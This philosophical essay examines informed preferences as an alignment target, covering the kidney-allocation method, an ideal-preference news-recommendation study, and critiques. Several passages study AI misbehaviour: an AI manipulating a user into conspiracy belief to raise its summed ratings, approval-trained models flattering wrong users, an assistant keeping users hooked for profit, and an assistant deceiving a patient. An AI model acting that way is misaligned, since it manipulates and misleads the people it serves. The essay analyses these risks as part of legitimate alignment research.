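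The economist John Harsanyi counted what people would prefer if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He excluded "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". Some philosophers object that leaving these out confuses what is good for a person with what is morally good. The objection matters much less for an alignment target, since a designer can combine the two. An assistant that followed Harsanyi would serve the saver's informed preferences about her own money and ignore any wish to see other people lose theirs.

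Gabriel's other complaint is that informed people may still want to harm themselves. On a full-information theory, if A+ wants something for A's own sake, it can't be bad for A overall. But people knowingly give up their own good for other reasons. The philosopher Robert Adams points out that someone may tell the truth because she loves truthfulness, even when it greatly harms her and benefits nobody. Sidgwick handled a related problem by counting only what a person desires for himself. That may exclude too much, since devoted parents seem to benefit when their children do well. Still, some such restriction is necessary, because an informed person wants many things that have little to do with her own good.

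### Do interests escape the dispute?

If a full-information theory is true, an assistant aligned with A's interests has to do what A+ would want for A's sake. That is the same as following A's informed preferences, except where those preferences are malicious, altruistic or otherwise not about A's own good. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang 2025) notes that Railton himself uses the term "objective interests" for the things that A+ would want A to want. He can call them objective because A may be wrong about them. Gabriel uses "objective" in a stronger sense, to mean that a person's interests don't depend only on what she wants.

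Gabriel could reply that full-information theories are false. He says that the most widespread accounts of well-being include several objective goods, and he considers it somewhat dubious to assume that well-being comes from satisfying preferences. But Heathwood quotes two philosophers, writing in 1999 and 2008, who thought the desire theory was probably the dominant account among both economists and philosophers. Neither side supports its claim with a count. The disagreement about well-being may be at least as wide as the disagreement about rationality that Gabriel wanted to avoid.

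Suppose the fund is honest, and the saver knows the odds and would still rather gamble than be sure of her house. The gamble is in her interest if her good is what she would want when informed, but probably not if security and shelter are good for her whatever she wants. So a designer who tells the assistant to serve her interests hasn't settled whether it should buy into the fund.

Gabriel's best reply is that people can agree on core goods such as health and security without agreeing on a theory of well-being. Someone who thinks only pleasure is good will value health because illness is unpleasant. A desire theorist will value it because almost everyone wants it, and Heathwood explains the appeal of friendship and knowledge in the same way. Others will say health is good in itself. This agreement resembles the overlapping consensus Gabriel recommends for moral principles. Relying on core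 goods is also more practical, because a designer can more easily find out what makes most people ill than what a particular person would want if she were informed.

But this agreement on core goods mainly covers cases in which following informed preferences would lead to the same result, since nearly everyone who is informed wants to be healthy and secure. People disagree about the saver who, once informed, would still rather gamble, the man who would still rather count grass, and the patient who understands her treatment and refuses it. In these cases the designer has to choose between the person's informed wishes and a list of goods. The agreement is therefore a better reason for an assistant to protect core goods by default, when it doesn't know what someone would want, than to override informed preferences when it knows them.

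## How have other researchers answered him, and can informed preferences be estimated?

The philosophers Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) argue in *The alignment problem's problem* that Gabriel is "too quick to dismiss idealized preferences", his fourth target. Their workshop paper sketches a theory of idealized observers and an empirical method for approximating what such observers would prefer. They think the theory and the method together answer his objections.

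Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) had already proposed a method of this kind for deciding which patient should get a donated kidney. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, they describe a transplant surgeon who was called at 3 a.m. because a donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose a recipient and no time to read the patients' charts, and he presumably liked some patients more than others. They want an AI that could predict what he would have said if he had been informed, clear-headed and fair.

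The idea of predicting informed opinion dates back at least to the 1970s, when the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall argued that Americans knew little about the death penalty and would find it unjust if they knew more. Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar tested his claim in 1976, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg consider it confirmed.

### The kidney method

Their method has roughly six steps:

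1. Ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of a patient should affect who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. Clarify the answers, merge duplicates and add features that ethicists have proposed.
3. Show the list to new participants, and sort the features into relevant, irrelevant and disputed.
4. Describe pairs of patients in whom the relevant features conflict, and ask who should get the kidney. Participants can also choose to flip a coin.
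5. Train a model to predict each participant's choices.
6. Correct the model for bias, ignorance and confusion.

In early surveys, the vast majority of participants said that race, gender, religion and wealth should not count. Almost all said that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should count. They disagreed about mental health, criminal records and dependents.

The fourth step uses choices because people seem better at naming the features that matter than at saying how much each one matters. But the number of possible choices grows very fast as features are added. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible patients and 523,776 pairs, so researchers have to pick the most informative pairs.

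To correct for bias, the researchers would hide features such as race from participants. Other features can still reveal race, as a postcode often does, so they would also compare how often the model gives the kidney to black patients and to otherwise similar white patients, and adjust the model if the rates differ.

They would correct for ignorance by giving participants different amounts of information and measuring how the answers change. If someone changes her answer and agrees that the new information is relevant, the later answer is probably closer to her real values.

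Confusion is harder to correct. The researchers could describe each patient by three, six or nine features. A participant who gives a feature great weight only when there are nine may be overwhelmed, or she may think the feature matters only in combination with the others. The two philosophers admit that it may be hard to tell which. They had not yet tested all of these corrections.

The correction for ignorance looks the most reliable of the three, because it uses what people say once they have the facts. The correction for confusion depends on the researcher's view of what counts as a mistake, the same difficulty that came up earlier with the saver's taste for risk.

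*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) raises a problem for the fifth step. The researchers interviewed 20 members of the public about kidney allocation, whether or not they had experience of it. Participants weighed the same features differently, simplified their decisions with rules of thumb, and sometimes changed their minds or felt unsure. They warn that a model of the wrong form will be less accurate and reliable, and that people may stop trusting it. Suppose someone first rules out heavy drinkers and then compares ages. A model that adds up points for each feature might predict most of her choices but fail on an unusual pair of patients. Correcting the model for her ignorance would not help, because it misdescribes how she decides. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common this problem is.

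### Does the method answer Hume?

Hume's objection is that informed and rational people can still want terrible things. The kidney method partly avoids this by requiring its ideal observers to be impartial as well as informed and rational. They would overrule a man who wanted to deny a rival a kidney out of spite, even if he had all his facts right. But impartiality is a moral standard, so requiring it moves the alignment target from informed preferences towards values, the sixth target on Gabriel's list.

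Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would deny that they impose this standard on anyone. They say most people criticise others for biased judgements, so the method only applies a rule people already accept. That is a good reply about most people, but it doesn't cover someone who openly thinks his own group should come first. What counts as a bias also depends on the surveys. If most participants thought that race should matter, the third step would list it as relevant, and telling them more about the patients might not change their minds. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they could exclude race on other grounds, but then those grounds, rather than participants' informed preferences, would rule it out. So the method meets Gabriel's objection only where people already condemn the preferences that worry him.

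The method also measures people's views about what should happen to strangers, while Gabriel's definition concerns what a person wants an AI to do for her. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg come closer to what Gabriel means when they discuss early trials of cancer drugs. Patients who join these trials often have unrealistically high hopes of benefiting. Researchers could try to find out whether they would still join if they understood the odds. Some might want to join however low the odds were, and that preference doesn't seem to need correcting.

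They also don't want the AI to make the decision. If it disagrees with the surgeon, he has a reason to think again or ask a colleague. A rough estimate of his informed judgement may be good enough for that, even if it is not good enough for a system that acts on its own.

### Should an assistant follow norms instead?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives nearly the opposite reply. It rejects preferences as the target, even informed ones, but calls informed preferences a partial solution. An assistant could infer what people would want if they knew more or thought harder. This handles cases where people change their minds because they have learned something.

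But people also change without becoming better informed. Someone may practise the violin hoping to grow to love it. At first she would rather see her friends in the evening, and later she would rather play. She may be well informed both times, so an assistant can't decide which preference to serve by asking what she would want if informed. The paper makes the same point about preferences that adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings.

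Its alternative is to align an AI with norms that suit the AI's role. A good assistant is aware of its uncertainty about what its user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It lets her values change without manipulating them, and may refuse to harm others. The people affected should negotiate these norms.

The paper argues that developers partly do this already. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind these raters favor. Developers usually ask raters which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which one they would like for themselves. But raters' own tastes still affect their ratings. Models trained for approval also learn to agree with users who are wrong, even though this isn't part of any sensible norm for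 assistants.

The ideal of a good assistant is vague, and the paper leaves society to settle what the ideal requires. One clear advantage is that an assistant following it can tell the saver the odds and ask what she wants, instead of predicting what she would want if she knew them. If the choice is urgent or she can't be reached, the assistant still has to predict.

Gabriel's later work goes in a similar direction. *Beyond Preferences* cites a 2023 paper he wrote with Atoosa Kasirzadeh to support its case for norms that fit an AI's social role. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* drops the simplification of one person and one AI, and treats alignment as a relationship between the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it favours one of them too much at another's expense, for example by keeping a user hooked for the developer's profit. On this view,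 even an assistant with a perfect estimate of its user's informed preferences would still have to consider the claims of the developer and society. This extends his 2020 position more than it reverses it, since he was already looking for principles that everyone could accept as fair.

### Asking people what they ideally want

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested an alternative to optimising news recommendations for clicks. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles and asked how much each person actually wanted to read each article, and how much they ideally would want to. They then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

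In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 posts, and each received one recommended article. It was either the one the models predicted they would actually most want to read, the one the models predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. Participants said whether they would choose the article, and then everyone read it regardless of their answer. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed. The scores are averages on a seven-point scale, except in the first row.

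| Measure | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People given their ideal recommendation were also willing to pay about 19 percent more for the service. The ideal system was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the other system was more likely to suggest a celebrity-style paternity scandal.

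Gabriel also uses the phrase "ideal preferences", but with a different meaning. Nobody gave these participants relevant facts or helped them reason before they rated the articles. Someone might ideally want to read financial tips that are bad advice, or might claim to want them because that sounds more respectable than wanting gossip. People who think they should read about finance will also tend to say that it did them good, and the experiment didn't check whether anyone's finances improved.

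What participants said after reading is better evidence of their informed preferences, since by then they knew what the article was like. But they enjoyed articles that matched their actual preferences more, while they thought articles that matched their ideal preferences were a better use of their time. A designer who wanted to follow their informed preferences would still have to decide which of these answers to count, although participants were slightly more willing to use the ideal system again, which counts in its favour.

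Another limit of asking people is that they often know which option they prefer without knowing how they reached that preference, as *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) points out. Someone can report that one plate of nachos looks better than another and have no idea why, so their explanation is poor evidence of how they would choose if the facts were different. The paper suggests combining what people say with other signals, such as their searches and how quickly they respond.

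### Preferences that an AI can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which linked the removal of cognitive biases to Gabriel's fourth target, gives reasons to doubt that researchers can recover a person's "true" preferences, if there are any. They would need either a full model of human error, which the paper argues cannot in general be learned from behaviour, or people in an ideal state of mind, which it argues nobody can reach. Telling the saver her odds doesn't require such a model or state of mind.

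The main problem the paper raises is that an AI may change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially rates this at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at +100. If the AI maximises the sum of his ratings at each moment, exposing him three times scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him is worthwhile for any system that plans at least three steps ahead.

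Informed preferences seem to handle Bob's case well. If the theories are false, an informed Bob wouldn't believe them, so his later enthusiasm wouldn't count. In the paper's terms, the designer picks one state of mind, θ\*, and has the AI maximise the sum over time of *R*<sub>θ\*</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the rating that a person in that state of mind would give to taking action *a* in situation *s* and ending up in situation *s*′.

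This doesn't solve every case. In an example the paper adapts from Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate it once he did. Neither version of Derek has to be wrong about any fact. If the assistant serves the informed preferences he has now, it would turn him into someone whose informed preferences oppose what it did.

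The paper compares eight rules for such cases and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. One rule lets the AI act only if every version of the person would think the result at least as good as the result of the AI doing nothing. This rule would protect Bob, but in many situations it would stop the AI from doing anything.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that people have fixed preferences to find. They argue that people construct their preferences through interaction, including when someone asks what they prefer. In well-known experiments, people were more willing to accept a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told the matching death rate.

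This affects how an assistant would inform the saver. It could say that the fund gives her an even chance of gaining £12,000, or that it gives her an even chance of losing £12,000. A full description includes both, but the assistant has to put one first. If her choice depends on the order, there may be no single answer to what she would want if informed. This is a serious problem for close decisions, but it matters less when the facts are decisive. Nobody who learns that a drink is poisoned will want it, however the warning is worded.

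Kanwal and Tran still give reflection a role, since one of their proposed limits on an AI is that a person should not look back on the whole course of events with too much regret. They write this as *D*(τ; θ<sub>T</sub>) ≤ ε, where τ is what happened, θ<sub>T</sub> is the person's final state of mind, *D* is how dissatisfied she is with τ in that state, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will allow.

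Hindsight is appealing as a test because people usually know more afterwards, but Bob would pass it, since he ends up pleased to be a conspiracy theorist. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* objects for the same reason to training an AI on final approval alone, which gives the AI an incentive to win that approval by any means. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine the test with other limits, including one on manipulation. Their model is a sketch, and a designer would still have to infer a state of mind that nobody can observe directly.

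### Is it enough that informed people would want it?

Some critics object to letting people's preferences decide how an AI behaves, however well informed those preferences are. Kazeev and Phan (2026), whose position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* called counterfactual questions a partial improvement, argue that an AI should be competent within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and that people's preferences could guide it only within those limits.

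Much of their evidence is about what people want now. They cite an estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide think children need physical punishment to be brought up properly. Some of these adults might change their minds if they knew about the harm it does, so the figure is a stronger argument against aligning AI with current preferences than against aligning it with informed ones.

Kazeev and Phan's argument about deception applies more directly. They discuss Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would tell some kindly lies if idealized humanity approved of them. The same could happen with one patient. Inflated confidence in a treatment can make her more likely to keep taking it, so if she knew everything, she might want her less informed self to believe that it works better than it does. An assistant aligned with her informed preferences would then have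 a reason to deceive her. Kazeev and Phan would forbid it to lie, whatever she would have wanted.

They still recommend research on systems that learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences. They defend their limits on the grounds that people aspire to them when reflecting on the AI they would want. They therefore disagree with a defender of informed preferences mainly about whether some rules should hold even if informed people would waive them.

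At least one developer uses reflection in a similarly limited way. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that reliance on Claude is acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. Reflective approval is not the document's only standard, since it also tells Claude to avoid even white lies. The constitution doesn't cite Gabriel, so its resemblance to his fourth target isn't evidence that he influenced it.
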